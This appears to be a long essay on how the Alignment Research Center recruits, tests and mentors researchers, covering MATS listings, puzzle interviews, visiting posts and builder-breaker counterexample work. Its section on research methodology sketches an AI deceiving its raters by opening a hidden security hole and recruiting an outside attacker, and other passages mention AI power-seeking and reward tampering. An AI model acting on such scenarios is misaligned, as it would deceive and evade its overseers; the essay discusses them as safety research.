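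The program pages are a better guide. ARC's entry on MATS's *Summer 2026* page, for the cohort that ran from June through August, lists criteria under two headings, "essential" and "preferred", and mentions that ARC might take someone based in London. The entry on MATS's *Autumn 2026* page, for the cohort of September 28 to December 4, adds a third heading for optional extras and no longer mentions London. These details match the two versions, so the ability was almost certainly essential for the summer cohort and preferred for the autumn one. MATS had already made the change by May 13, when autumn applications were still open, so Christiano's return three months later can't have caused it.

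One change between neighboring cohorts is weak evidence of a trend. MATS also widened the required background from mathematics to mathematics, physics or computer science, and dropped theoretical physics from the list of useful extras. It added two essential criteria, good communication about technical topics and an interest in ARC's higher-level agenda. ARC may have wanted more applicants. Few undergraduates can know whether they do good research without a formal problem, because their courses nearly always give them one, and some strong candidates may not have applied because the skill was listed as "essential".

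The change also made some sense given the projects. The summer page gave theoretical, philosophical and empirical work equal weight, and included the vague question of how to use heuristic arguments for anomaly detection. By autumn, most projects were theoretical, and the examples were fairly definite tasks, either designing an estimation algorithm or breaking one. A newcomer can do either without first deciding what the problem is.

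Even so, autumn applicants could expect vague problems. ARC's projects belonged to the theory track, for which MATS wanted people willing to work on problems "where the right formalization is itself part of the work". In its general advice, MATS tells people who mainly want "tightly scoped tasks with well-defined answers" to reconsider applying. And since an AI disproved ARC's conjecture about estimators, ARC has shifted effort from formal problems toward conceptual ones. The ability that MATS downgraded in the spring is probably worth more to ARC now than it was then.

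### Why would anyone drop their other work?

A hiring notice also has to persuade people that the work is worth doing. In 2023, a reader who sounded experienced commented that they couldn't see why solving the open problems in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* would be useful or interesting. The paper was ARC's main advertisement for its research, and these problems, which were about estimators, were its chief contribution.

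The reader objected partly because ARC hadn't shown that its problems were good ones. Many random mathematical statements are open, and nobody cares about them. Mathematicians value a famous open problem because a proof would need new insight or settle many other questions, or because the statement itself clears up an old confusion. The paper covered possible uses in machine learning only briefly, in its final appendix. But the appendix also states, as the reader pointed out in a comment on ARC's notice, that "it should not be obvious" that the method would achieve either of its two main goals. Someone deciding whether to drop their current work would have to trust a vision that ARC hadn't yet explained.

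The reader admitted not studying the paper closely and saw clear advantages in the job. ARC replied that the criticism was reasonable. It had written a little about how estimators might help with ELK, but called that writing "not particularly clear" and incomplete. ARC had concentrated on finding estimators because it was fairly convinced they would help and saw designing them as the main technical risk. It hoped to write a better pitch within weeks.

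In the meantime, it sketched a second use that it called much more straightforward, which was to estimate the probability that an AI will behave catastrophically and train the AI to lower that probability. Besides catching failures too rare to find by testing, an estimator could cover situations that developers can't produce. For example, developers might recognize real evidence that an AI could seize power but be unable to fake it convincingly in a laboratory. If the estimator could work directly from a description of such situations, developers could correct the AI's behavior in them before any occurred.

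ARC told the reader that it had considered this use in less detail than the one for ELK. But two years later, *Competing with sampling* put essentially this plan first, and the work on anomaly detection that ARC favored when it replied is now mostly on hold.

This matters for hiring because asking whether a problem is worth solving is a large part of research taste. A weak pitch may put off the applicants who ask that question most and keep those who are happy to be handed a hard problem. ARC needs some people who ask it. In 2023 it spent a significant portion of its time on research priorities and wanted new members to help set them. MATS required applicants for the autumn cohort to be interested in ARC's agenda, which may help select such people, although it is easier to claim interest in an agenda than good judgment about it.

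### Interviews and puzzles

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) published two notices for its 2022 hiring round, and they describe slightly different tests. The one posted to online forums lists a series of interviews of one to two hours each, then a paid one-day work sample. The one on ARC's website lists a single two-hour remote interview, then a day on site. The website notice is probably the later one, because it also invites interns, and ARC began advertising separately for interns on January 3, 2022. ARC may have shortened the process once applications arrived, or the two notices may describe the same process loosely.

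Neither notice describes the interviews. Two hours would be long enough for a short round of builder and breaker. An interviewer could propose a way to train the reporter, wait for a counterexample, patch the proposal and see whether the applicant attacked the patch or repeated the old objection. This would show whether the applicant can imagine a specific failure and state it clearly. It would also favor people who think quickly in front of others over slower thinkers who might find a better counterexample the next day.

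A day-long test shows more about an applicant, but less than one might expect, because Xu can spend a day or two on just one of his four modes of work. An applicant with a single day has to rush through all four or show only one.

In 2023, ARC put a written test in front of the day on site:

| Stage in 2023 | What it can show about skill with counterexamples | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Three-hour take-home test of mathematics and computer science puzzles | Whether the applicant can find a flaw in a precise claim | Whether the applicant can choose a claim worth attacking |
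| 30-minute non-technical call | Almost nothing directly, though it may show why the applicant wants the job | Any technical skill |
| One-day interview on site | How the applicant responds when someone breaks or repairs an idea | How the applicant works after weeks without progress |

ARC hasn't published the puzzles, but an invented one shows how such a test can measure an applicant's ability to find counterexamples. A shopkeeper gives change by always handing over the largest coin that isn't more than the amount still owed. Does this always use the fewest coins? With coins worth 1, 3 and 4, the shopkeeper gives 6 as 4 + 1 + 1, which takes three coins, while 3 + 3 takes two. An examiner can check this counterexample in seconds.

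If the coins are worth 1, 5, 10 and 25, the rule always uses the fewest coins, so there is no counterexample to find. The applicant eventually has to suspect this and try to prove the rule correct. This is closer to research, because nobody has told the applicant which outcome to expect. It is still far easier than ARC's work, where the claim may be too vague to prove and a good researcher might ask why the problem matters.

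A reader of the 2023 notice asked whether ARC wanted people at the level of mathematical olympiads, which are timed student competitions with very hard problems. ARC answered that its questions varied but were generally easier than that and should be accessible to graduates with a relevant background. It said it was ultimately interested in research ability rather than in solving self-contained problems under timed conditions, so it also looked at other signals, such as a research record. It added that research ability is "unfortunately very hard" to assess.

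ARC was right to keep the puzzles moderate. A moderate test can still screen out people who would struggle with the mathematics. A harder one would have separated the best puzzle solvers from the good ones, a distinction ARC doesn't care about. Unlike the puzzles, a research record covers real problems over several years, but published papers usually leave out failed algorithms and the counterexamples that broke them, so a reader can't easily tell how the researcher reached the results.

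In the 2023 notice, ARC also suggested three kinds of work that applicants could look at to test themselves: a pair of exact questions about completing matrices, an informal essay on recognizing patterns in the Game of Life, and the known faults of cumulant propagation, described in an appendix to its paper. ARC warned that the matrix questions were unusually difficult and well posed, and that much of its research fell between exact and informal. An applicant who spent a weekend trying to fix cumulant propagation would probably learn more about their own suitability than ARC could learn from three hours of puzzles.

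A take-home test of this kind is also less reliable than it was. An AI that can disprove ARC's own conjecture could presumably solve puzzles easier than olympiad problems, so a correct answer written at home no longer proves that the candidate found it. ARC's current page doesn't describe any interview stages, and the team may have changed them since.

Applicants who come through MATS go through its general admissions process first. About 2,200 people applied for its tenth cohort, apparently the summer 2026 one, according to *B2 — Stream–applicant matching*, an analysis of MATS's admissions. A language model screened out those who clearly fell below a minimum standard, and language models then scored the rest against set criteria. Applicants chose particular mentors only in the third stage, so someone with a gift for counterexamples but a thin application could have failed before any ARC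 researcher saw their name. For the autumn cohort, applicants could choose mentors one stage earlier, and MATS asked theory-track applicants for evidence of hard formal work, ideally in writing. Further tests depended on the mentors, and MATS doesn't say which tests ARC used.

### The visit as a test

Short tests show little about research ability, so the Alignment Research Center (ARC) relies on watching people do research. In 2022 it preferred a longer trial where possible but accepted that this wasn't practical for everyone. By 2023 it had created visiting researcher posts of one to three months, with the stated purpose of assessing whether someone would suit a full-time role. ARC now offers these posts all year, typically for ten weeks, and most of its team joined that way.

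A ten-week visit has about 50 working days. If a visitor changes emphasis every day or two, as Xu does, the team can watch 25 to 50 changes, compared with at most one in a day on site. The visitor will propose algorithms that fail and have to decide each time whether to patch them. Some searches for counterexamples will find nothing, and colleagues can see whether the visitor gives up too early or continues too long. They can also see which problems the visitor picks when nobody assigns one.

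In 2023 ARC expected to invite around half of its visitors to join full-time, which would make the visit a serious test. ARC has never published how many it actually invited. It has since said that most team members started as visitors, but that could be true whether it kept 90% of its visitors or 10%.

The true figure would also reflect more than skill with counterexamples. ARC describes the visit as a way for both sides to check that they are a good fit, so a visitor may leave because of the location, the subject or a better offer. Money and space can matter too. In 2023 ARC had no fixed number of posts and planned to hire based on the strength of the applications, but it said there was a limit to how fast it could grow. It would very likely want to reconsider anyone it had turned down for lack of capacity.

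Some mistakes take longer than ten weeks to appear. The team had worked for about six months on the conjecture that an AI disproved. A visitor could have spent a whole appointment on it, proved useful special cases and impressed everyone, and the team still wouldn't have known whether that visitor would have spotted the strategic mistake, which its own senior members had missed.

Applicants can skip the visit, but ARC now says that this path has "significantly higher requirements", which it doesn't list. In 2023 it expected to offer permanent posts directly only to people with a "legible research track-record", meaning one that outsiders can readily judge. The arrangement is reasonable, since a long record can partly replace a trial. But it favors people who can spare ten weeks, which may be harder for an established researcher with a family and a permanent job elsewhere than for a recent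 graduate.

MATS gives ARC another way to try out researchers. Both 2026 listings require applicants to be potentially interested in joining ARC full-time by September 2027, so the fellowship is partly a recruitment channel. Fellows can apply to extend their research by 6 to 12 months, and across the whole program MATS has recently accepted roughly 80% of those who apply. An extension would let ARC watch someone work on a project that lasts as long as the one that failed.

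The people who judge a visitor's trial also set the agenda the visitor is working on. In a 2026 essay for mathematicians, Hilton recommended ARC as one of the most promising places for them to contribute to AI safety, but said he didn't think anyone in the field had exactly the right ideas yet. His main hope was that "someone with fresh eyes will spot something crucial" that everyone else is missing. A visitor who did so might spend most of the ten weeks arguing that ARC should work on something else, and the team would have to decide whether the visitor was a bad fit or had found an important counterexample.

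## How newcomers are supervised

According to MATS, ARC assigns each MATS fellow a mentor, the researcher who best suits the fellow's skills and interests. The two then discuss possible projects and choose one that fits both ARC's research goals and the fellow's preferences. Most fellows work on several projects during their stay, and some work with more than one mentor.

### Choosing a problem and splitting it

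Fellows come from different fields, and work on the matching sampling principle is easy to divide among them. In his June 2026 post for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Winer suggests asking one academic to extend the team's estimators to transformers, another to think about Turing machines, and another to look at something from condensed matter physics. Each would start with functions they already understood. Winer says ARC still learns important lessons from every new architecture, so a project that suits a newcomer can also be useful to the team.

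Other problems are harder to hand over. ARC eventually wants to estimate how a network behaves on real users' questions, which ARC knows only through examples. Winer says that this problem has recently become a series of bounded technical questions, but that they still require too much background for outsiders. He thinks the team could separate out some manageable pieces with a little work.

In 2023, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) said it typically broke problems into more manageable subproblems. Winer's simplest example of working with real data shows how this can help. Suppose the inputs x follow a bell curve with variance 1 and an unknown mean μ, and a researcher has 100 samples and wants the average of f(x). One subproblem is to estimate μ from the samples, which is ordinary statistics. The other is to calculate the average of f for a bell curve with that mean, which is the kind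 of estimation ARC already works on.

As an invented example, let f(x) = x² and μ = 1, so the true average is 2. Averaging x² over the samples gives an expected squared error of 0.06, while estimating μ and then calculating the average gives about 0.04. A newcomer could work on either the estimation or the calculation without having mastered the other.

### Check-ins and time alone

In 2023, ARC's researchers worked independently most of the time and checked in with a research advisor often, for example twice a week. In 2026, MATS tells fellows to expect at least one hour-long meeting a week with their mentor, and says two to three hours a week is not uncommon. It also expects a typical fellow to spend about 25% of their time collaborating with other researchers or learning about their work.

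A newcomer who works 40 hours a week for ten weeks would spend 10 to 30 hours with a mentor and about 100 hours on shared work. They would spend the other 270 to 290 hours, or roughly 70% of the stay, working mostly alone.

It's hard to tell whether newcomers now get more supervision than they did in 2023, because the older notice described the whole team and didn't say how long a check-in lasted. The frequency of check-ins may matter more than their length. Xu starts to worry after about three days in one mode of work, and a newcomer who meets a mentor on Monday and gets stuck on Tuesday could lose most of a week waiting for the next meeting. MATS encourages fellows to work with anyone at ARC, including other visitors, and with outside experts, so they don't have to wait.

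No visitor has published a detailed account of a check-in. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* mentions only regular meetings about bottlenecks. Xu's advice suggests that a newcomer might bring a concrete example or algorithm to these meetings, since he counts either as progress but distrusts a mere feeling of understanding more. A mentor can also test an example on the spot.

In 2023 the team also held a weekly meeting, often discussed research priorities there, and wanted new members to take part. The meeting may have been the best chance to learn research taste, because newcomers could hear senior researchers argue about which problems to drop. MATS's 2026 pages don't mention it.

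### Finding a counterexample as a first project

MATS's current page lists "coming up with counterexamples to existing algorithm proposals" as a possible project, alongside designing new estimation algorithms. This suits a beginner because someone else has already chosen the problem and stated an algorithm precisely enough to test. The mentor can usually confirm a counterexample in a single meeting.

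A Sudoku problem shows how this might go. It comes from *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (2025), a Harvard undergraduate thesis that Gabriel Wu wrote mostly while he was a visiting researcher at ARC. (He is not the Wilson Wu on ARC's staff.) Wu credits the example to Mark Xu. The task is to estimate the number of ways to fill a 9 × 9 grid so that every row, column and 3 × 3 box contains each digit once.

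The crudest estimate starts with all 9⁸¹ ways to fill the grid and treats the 27 rules as independent. Each rule holds with probability 9!/9⁹, so the estimate is about 0.00003 valid grids, which is absurd. A better estimate starts with the (9!)⁹ grids in which every box is already correct. Each row or column takes three cells from each of three boxes, and there are 504 ways to fill the three cells from each box, so a row or column is correct with probability 9!/504³, or about 0.0028. Treating the 18 rows and columns as independent gives about 15,000 valid grids, while the true number is about 7 × 10²¹.

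Wu notes that the second estimate leaves out correlations between the rules. A newcomer could find one of them without advanced mathematics. Three correctly filled boxes side by side contain each digit three times. If the top two rows are correct, they use each digit twice, so the bottom row must be correct too, and the estimate should not include a factor of 0.0028 for it. The estimate includes six of these unnecessary factors, three for rows and three for columns, and removing them raises it to about 3 × 10¹⁹.

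This estimate is still more than 200 times too low. The top two rows aren't independent either, since one row can't use the digits that the other takes from the same box. Using the exact number of ways to fill three adjacent boxes, instead of assuming independence, brings the estimate to within 1% of the true count. By this point the newcomer has found a case where an algorithm fails, repaired the algorithm twice and learned how much each mistake affected the estimate.

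ARC's own proposals are harder to break, and nobody has published the answers. A newcomer may also search for weeks without finding a counterexample. The mentor can reduce this risk by choosing a proposal that the team suspects is weak, though this gives the newcomer less practice in deciding what to attack.

### Two physicists' first visits

Winer's 2026 essay *AI Chased Me From Academia* gives the fullest account of learning to work at ARC. When he became interested in alignment, a friend at ARC gave him a giant reading list. In 2023 he visited for a week and worked on approximating the permanent of a Wishart matrix, a type of random matrix. He was ready to do the mathematics, but embarrassed himself when he tried to explain what it had to do with AI safety. Asking other employees didn't help. Christiano's explanations did, but the feeling of understanding faded once Christiano left the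 room.

Winer blames this on how much ARC then depended on one person's vision. Everyone else knew the outline of that vision, but he found their understanding brittle, especially his own. A newcomer in that position can still solve an assigned problem, but can't easily judge whether a different one would be more useful.

*My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* was written by a physicist who had an easier time as Winer's guest in December 2025. The physicist had previously known ARC only for ELK and had struggled to turn that problem into experiments. But the account clearly explains, in the physicist's own words, why ARC wants to estimate rare risks from an AI's structure instead of relying on tests. The physicist compares this to bridge engineering, where nobody would accept "bridges don't collapse all that often" as a safety case.

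Both visitors quickly got problems that suited them, but only the 2025 visitor could explain afterward what the problems were for. ARC had probably become better at explaining itself, although the later visitor also stayed twice as long and could read a clear public explanation that didn't exist in 2023. Two weeks is too short to show whether a visitor has become better at finding counterexamples, which would take many rounds of proposing, failing and trying again.

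### Trying to break the whole agenda

Winer returned for a short visit in April 2025 and a ten-week stay that summer. ARC's plan still made no sense to him, and he half hoped that his questions would make the organization collapse, freeing its researchers to do something more useful. Early in the stay, he listed everything ARC would have to achieve, guessed the probability of each step and multiplied them to get 8.5%. (He asks readers to treat this as no more than an order of magnitude.)

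Winer first took the 8.5% figure as a good reason to give up. Another summer visitor, rather than a mentor, taught him a lesson in research taste by pointing out that an 8.5% chance of protecting everyone from rogue AI was a very big deal. Winer also found that his colleagues' own estimates weren't much higher.

After a car hit Christiano, the team had to continue without him, and under Hilton's leadership it wrote down the matching sampling principle. Winer tried to break the principle, but Victor Lecomte "swatted aside all the counterexamples" he came up with. Winer's one-sentence account is the most direct published description of a newcomer playing breaker at ARC. He doesn't say what the counterexamples were or why they failed. He says that by the end of the summer several people, including him, could explain the agenda to outsiders.

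David Matolcsi began with nearly the same plan but had a much worse experience. In *If you don’t believe in your work, consider looking for other options* (2025), he recalls that he was skeptical from the start and told himself that either ARC would convince him or he would show that the agenda couldn't work. He spent most of his 15 months asking Christiano and Xu versions of the same three questions. They always answered kindly, and convincingly enough that he usually couldn't reply on the spot. When he went back to his room to think, he found that he had never really understood the answers. Within half a year, they were repeating the same arguments.

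Matolcsi gives a slightly stylized account of his attempts to explain mechanistic anomaly detection to friends. They object that an alarm for unusual behavior would go off whenever anything unfamiliar happened. He answers that faking a camera image is fragile, so deleting some of the AI's actions makes the image inconsistent. They ask what happens if the AI builds another robot to tamper with the cameras. He says that ARC actually wants to delete arguments for why the cameras would show something, and to construct those arguments so that they carry over to actions the AI has delegated. They ask what that means, and he can't tell them.

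The robot was a good counterexample to the version about deleting actions. But the repair relied on a kind of argument that nobody had defined, so a breaker had nothing definite to attack. More frequent check-ins probably wouldn't have helped, since Matolcsi already had plenty of access to the two people who thought most about these questions.

A colleague replied that Matolcsi might be missing only finer details, because his objections were already several layers deep in the argument. Matolcsi answered that outsiders usually reached the same points within minutes. They agreed that he might have misunderstood something but disagreed about how basic it was. Matolcsi described his coworkers as nice and receptive to his doubts.

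Winer may simply have been easier to persuade, but he also had a more precise statement to attack, which may explain some of the difference. In a 2026 comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, one of Matolcsi's critical posts, someone who had just returned to ARC (evidently Christiano) wrote that the team now had much clearer answers to most of Matolcsi's questions. He called the answers "less ambiguous, more falsifiable", though he wasn't sure Matolcsi would find them more comforting.

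### From visitor to mentor

Neyman's career shows how quickly a newcomer can take on central work. In a 2025 post for the Alignment Research Center, he says he first interned there in 2022. He was a doctoral student in theoretical computer science at the time, and by the end of the year he had co-written *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. He recounts in *My thesis Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology explained* (2024) that he finished his doctorate in seven semesters so that he could work on alignment.

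One chapter of the thesis was joint work with ARC's researchers on estimating how often a circuit outputs 1. In it, Neyman gives an efficient algorithm that satisfies two formal requirements. He had learned to find the flaw in his own proposal and publish it too, so he also explains that the algorithm isn't good enough because irrelevant information can easily change its estimates.

ARC didn't count Neyman among its three permanent theorists in June 2023. By December, he was introducing himself in *Heuristic Arguments* (Neyman, 2023) as a theoretical researcher at ARC. Two years later he was the lead author of the post explaining the matching sampling principle, and in 2026 an earlier version of the MATS page listed him as a mentor.

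ARC offered Winer a job toward the end of his 2025 summer stay, but he tried to divide his time between Berkeley and the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where he was a physicist. He took with him a problem that was far from the rest of the team's work and seemed suited to working alone. He now calls this "a very bad plan". His colleagues could have used his input, and he still needed theirs to understand the full agenda. In December 2025 he decided to join full-time.

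That same month, Winer hosted the visiting physicist, only a few months after finishing his own trial. The earlier MATS page already listed him as a mentor, though it gave his title as research collaborator. New mentors like Winer can probably remember exactly what confused them, which helps them explain things, but they have had less time to see which promising ideas fail.

Gabriel Wu was supervised during a visit to ARC that, as far as the public lists show, did not lead to a permanent post. He thanks seven ARC researchers for their mentorship, including Neyman, who commented on a draft. He also thanks a Harvard professor for teaching him over four years to think like a theoretical computer scientist, so his skills did not come only from ARC.

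Wu and Hilton tested ways of estimating how often a small language model produces a very rare output. The methods based on ARC's ideas beat ordinary sampling but did worse than importance sampling, which deliberately looks for inputs likely to produce the output. Matolcsi considers this a negative but inconclusive result for ARC's agenda. Hilton still put his name to the work, which teaches a newcomer that counterexamples to ARC's own ideas are worth reporting. In another project, Wu used an estimator of this kind to train a small network and often got better accuracy than with the standard method.

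### Working with AI

In March 2025 Wu also thanked language models for writing large amounts of his research code. In August 2026 Christiano wrote that ARC's researchers were using extensive AI assistance, and that he wanted to hire someone to help the team automate itself as quickly as possible. A machine-written summary on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*, evidently of this job, lists the duties as building AI systems for hard mathematical research tasks, making tools for researchers and testing new models. The salary was $200,000 to $600,000.

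ARC has not said which tasks it still wants newcomers to do themselves. Coding is the easiest to hand to AI, as in the contest entry where a person chose the directions and Claude wrote all the estimator code. Conceptual work seems harder to hand over for now. Christiano thinks AI systems may continue to produce conceptual research that seems good but isn't.

Searching for counterexamples is more exposed to automation, because the features that suit it to beginners also suit it to AI. Winer writes in his essay that he worries lattice QCD, a method physicists use to calculate how quarks interact, is an exception to the team's "error-sum conjectures", and his colleagues took the worry seriously. These conjectures are apparently the ones about cumulative error, one of which an OpenAI model later disproved.

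A newcomer with access to such a model could get the answer to a first project in an afternoon and learn very little. A mentor might instead ask the newcomer to predict where the algorithm will fail before anyone consults the AI, and then to work out whether the AI's counterexample exposes a real obstacle or a careless definition. Hilton and colleagues had years of experience breaking algorithms by hand when they made that judgment, and nobody yet knows how well someone without that experience would do.

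## Whether the skill carries over to other work

Skill at finding counterexamples might carry over in several ways. Mathematicians and physicists may bring it to ARC, outsiders may learn it from ARC's published examples, and people who learned it at ARC may use it in other jobs. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others. For instance, even if every set theorist did well at ARC, that wouldn't show that ARC's researchers would do well at a company that trains large models.

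### Mathematicians and physicists at ARC

A reader of the Alignment Research Center's 2023 hiring notice asked why a background in physics would help. An ARC researcher replied that the team's kind of mathematical problem solving seemed common across theoretical physics, but called this "just my impression as a non-physicist".

The experiences of Winer and the guest who wrote *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* have since supported this, at least for problems that someone else had chosen. Both visitors came from statistical physics, which is close to ARC's work. Much of ARC's daily work is combinatorics, which is largely the mathematics of counting arrangements, and statistical physicists count the possible arrangements of huge numbers of particles. Cumulants are also a standard tool in statistical physics.

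Some of their colleagues came from more distant fields. According to the biographies that MATS publishes, Hilton has a doctorate in set theory, where a common task is to build a mathematical world in which some plausible statement fails. Lecomte studied computational complexity at Stanford, a field in which people routinely imagine an input that would make an algorithm fail. Robinson specialized in algebraic number theory. Wilson Wu's background was closer, since he had already worked on other mathematical approaches to interpreting networks. These fields have few facts in common, so what the researchers bring is probably a habit of making claims exact and then testing them.

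But they all had to satisfy ARC before appearing on any list of its researchers, and there is no comparison group of people without mathematical training. ARC was willing to hire such people in early 2022, but it hasn't said whether it did or how they performed.

Matolcsi's experience suggests that the transfer may not be easy. In *David Matolcsi's Shortform*, he recalls that he thought of himself mainly as a mathematician, yet couldn't answer basic questions about ARC's heuristic arguments, the team's older name for explanations of what a network does. Friends asked him for their "type signature", meaning what sort of object such an argument is. Mathematical training teaches people to ask that question, but it didn't help him answer it. He adds that colleagues who worked on lower-level questions could reasonably defer to others about the big picture. Mathematics seems to carry over best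 to those lower-level questions, where the problem is already defined.

### Learning from published examples

Christiano thinks people learn to tell useful vague stories by repeatedly making them precise. If so, the skill sounds difficult to acquire by reading. "The AI deceives the people who rate its videos" is a vague story, and in *My research methodology* he suggests ways to make it precise. The AI might change configuration files in a way that opens a security hole nobody understands, then send an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. Its job might have been to help design a computing cluster, with the attacker able to corrupt the tests of the cluster's performance. The storyteller can also specify how the AI searches for plans, and that it spends 10% of its budget on human ratings.

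Every detail added to a story is another chance for it to contradict itself. A researcher who has filled in many vague stories can presumably guess which ones would stay consistent. Reading only the finished story provides little of this practice. Christiano's account also implies a limit on transfer, because a researcher who has made fifty stories about Bayes nets precise has mostly trained their intuition on Bayes nets.

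The ELK report is better than most papers in this respect because it includes the failed attempts. Akash, the contest participant who wanted to rank proposals by probability, wrote that most of the report's value to him came from seeing the builder-breaker method used. He said the contest format forced him to think through why a training strategy might produce a human simulator. He guessed that at least 100 people had engaged with ELK, and quite plausibly more than 500. Some went on weekend retreats about it, and others traded proposals over lunch.

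Akash was describing what he understood, which is easier to gain than the ability to break a new proposal. He also saw a good deal of confusion, with people asking him whether a solution to ELK would solve the whole alignment problem and how anyone was supposed to have built the powerful predictor safely in the first place. They had evidently learned the method before they knew what a solution would achieve. Winer had similar trouble on his first visit to ARC, so the confusion wasn't limited to outsiders.

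Someone working alone could get some of the missing practice by covering each of the breaker's replies in the ELK report and writing their own before looking. A match gives them good feedback, but if the replies differ, they have no mentor to tell them whether they have found a new counterexample or just a bad one.

### Other uses for builder and breaker

Abram Demski, an alignment theorist, extended the method to confused concepts in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022). "Deconfusion" means replacing a vague idea with one clear enough to reason about. Demski's exercise begins with the whole problem of avoiding an AI catastrophe. The player proposes plans and attacks them until one, stated in ordinary English, looks plausible. The player then asks which terms in the plan need a stricter definition before anyone can judge it. Trying to define those terms may reveal more concepts that need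 clarifying.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a builder proposes training an AI never to manipulate people. The breaker describes one AI that tells a patient an accurate but frightening diagnosis, which changes what the patient does, and another that says only true things but chooses them to swing a vote. If the builder wants to allow the first and forbid the second, "manipulate" can't mean changing someone's behavior, because the first AI does that, and it can't mean lying, because the second AI doesn't lie. The breaker has helped the builder see that the plan depends on what "manipulate" means, even before finding a flaw in any training method.

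Demski also drops the worst-case standard where it doesn't suit the problem. A builder can argue that a plan will probably work if they state the assumptions that make each counterexample improbable. The breaker can then point out that one unlikely counterexample suggests many more of the same kind. If a plan has 50 independent ways to fail, each with a 1% chance, the chance that at least one happens is about 40%. This partly answers Akash, who wanted probabilities and couldn't see how they fitted into the method.

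Demski measures a plan's safety margin by the number of its assumptions that can fail without ruining it. Suppose a builder has three assumptions, A, B and C, and three separate arguments for safety, each using a different pair of them. If any one assumption is false, one argument remains, so the margin is one. Demski points out that the number is easy to inflate by accepting weak arguments.

He also describes a mistake people make when learning from published counterexamples. Breakers often say that an AI might tamper with its own reward signal, and readers take this as a confident forecast that it will. The breaker only means that the training signal can't rule it out. A plan that relied on the AI tampering with its reward would be about as bad as one that relied on it not doing so.

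An exercise posted in June 2023 differs more from ARC's version. The player writes down a proposal for avoiding catastrophe that seems to have a decent chance, then picks its weakest-looking part and adds detail until something breaks. One example proposal is to build an "oracle", an AI that only makes predictions and never acts. The breaker points out that six months later another laboratory might build an AI that does act, and the oracle does nothing to stop it. The builder replies that the oracle could evaluate plans for persuading the other laboratory to stop. In a further round, the breaker might ask whether an AI that helps choose whom to persuade, and how, is still only predicting.

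Players in the exercise are supposed to ignore far-fetched flaws and find one or two that matter, which is nearly the reverse of ARC's worst-case standard. Someone good at the exercise would have practiced judging which flaws are serious, but might have to unlearn dismissing strange ones. Its author, who also ran it as a workshop, calls it the only way they know to train big-picture intuitions about which solutions are promising. They treat changing your mind or filling in missing details as a sign that you are doing the exercise properly. A player can do both and still end up wrong, and the exercise doesn't include a test of whether people get better at it.

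### Contestants who caught each other's mistakes

The White-Box Estimation Challenge is more useful as evidence because contestants could check their claims by experiment. Several added a term for skewness, or lopsidedness, to the usual bell-curve formula for a neuron's average output and reported that it made their estimates worse. jamesrahenry's census traces several of these results to a sign error in the derivation. With the right sign and exact cumulants, the term improved the final estimate about tenfold.

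A small test case exposes the error. Let X be an exponentially distributed waiting time with a mean of 1. Its standard deviation is 1 and its skewness is 2. Waiting times are never negative, so ReLU leaves X unchanged and the true average output is exactly 1. The bell-curve formula gives 1.083. The skewness term is 0.081 in size, so subtracting it gives 1.003, while adding it gives 1.164.

The contestants had rejected a good correction because of a faulty counterexample, and another contestant found the fault without a mentor at ARC. But they were right that applying the correction inside the network, layer by layer, made the estimates worse even with the right sign. The errors of different layers partly cancel, so fixing some of them can increase the total error. If one layer contributes an error of +3 and the next contributes −3, correcting only the first leaves a total of −3 instead of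 0. Several people had confused this effect with the fault in the counterexample.

It's harder to say what the contestants learned. Nobody tested them beforehand, and the people who published their methods were a small, unusual group. One of them scanned 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 with better scores than their own, nearly all without any public explanation. The Alignment Research Center also encouraged contestants to use language models as much as they liked and didn't require them to understand the resulting code. One contestant replied to the census that AI tools had done most of the work, adding "I was kind of worthless this phase 1". Outsiders can evidently break estimation algorithms with AI, but this doesn't show whether they could then break one without it.

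### Where people go after ARC

Few former researchers have left a public record of what they did next. Robinson is the best documented case of someone continuing the work elsewhere. MATS lists him as an independent mentor in London for its winter 2026 cohort, with projects on mechanistic estimation, heuristic explanations of mathematical statements and the theory of heuristic arguments. He plans to let each fellow try a few problems and expects them to focus almost entirely on one by the third week. Because he is teaching what he worked on at ARC, if his fellows do well, it will show that ARC's methods can work in another city but not that they help with a different subject.

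Matolcsi moved much further, to the European AI Office, where he works on enforcing regulation. He also had an offer from the UK's AI Security Institute, and thought he would more likely than not get one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization that shares a building with ARC. He says he spent his afternoons reading papers from other branches of AI safety until he had enough context to use his non-mathematical skills, and he doesn't credit ARC's training for any of these opportunities. He compares enforcement to a strategy game in which playing your cards well earns you more cards, and now enjoys it more than any research job he has had.

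Breaking algorithms might be decent preparation for a regulator's job, since a regulator who reads a company's safety case has good reason to look for situations it overlooks. Matolcsi doesn't say that it was. Since leaving ARC, he has used the skill most clearly in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, where he applied it to ARC's own research.

There is less evidence about short-term visitors. One post on the Alignment Research Center's blog credits work to six researchers, visitors and collaborators, including Robinson and Matolcsi, but the blog doesn't cover the other four's later jobs. The physicist who visited in December 2025 hoped to keep thinking about ARC's problems, which again would be the same kind of work.

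### Why careers can't show that training works

A longer list of successful alumni would also be weak evidence that ARC teaches the skill. Suppose 20 visitors arrive, 10 of them already good at finding counterexamples, and ARC keeps those 10. Its whole staff would be skilled even if nobody had learned anything. The staff list would look the same if none of the 20 had the skill on arrival, 10 acquired it at ARC, and ARC kept those 10.

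ARC could distinguish the two cases by testing visitors when they arrive and again when they leave. It would still need to find out whether ten weeks of hard mathematical work elsewhere would have helped as much. Comparing visitors who stay on at ARC with those who don't doesn't solve the problem, because ARC chooses who stays and some visitors leave for better offers.

Researchers who study scientific careers face the same difficulty, because famous mentors attract the best students. *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020) used records of nearly 40,000 scientists in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics, who had published more than a million papers between 1960 and 2017. The study matched mentors who had similar records and reputations at the time and whose students looked equally promising. Some of those mentors later won scientific prizes.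 Students who had trained with them before the prize were two to four times as likely as their matched counterparts to win prizes themselves, enter the US National Academy of Sciences or become scientific stars.

This is decent evidence that students can learn something from a mentor that isn't visible in the mentor's publication record, plausibly research taste. It is weaker evidence about ARC. Matching can only account for what the records contain, so the future prizewinners may have chosen students with promise that the data missed. Doctoral students also spend years with a supervisor, while visitors spend about ten weeks at ARC. Finally, prizes measure recognition as well as skill.

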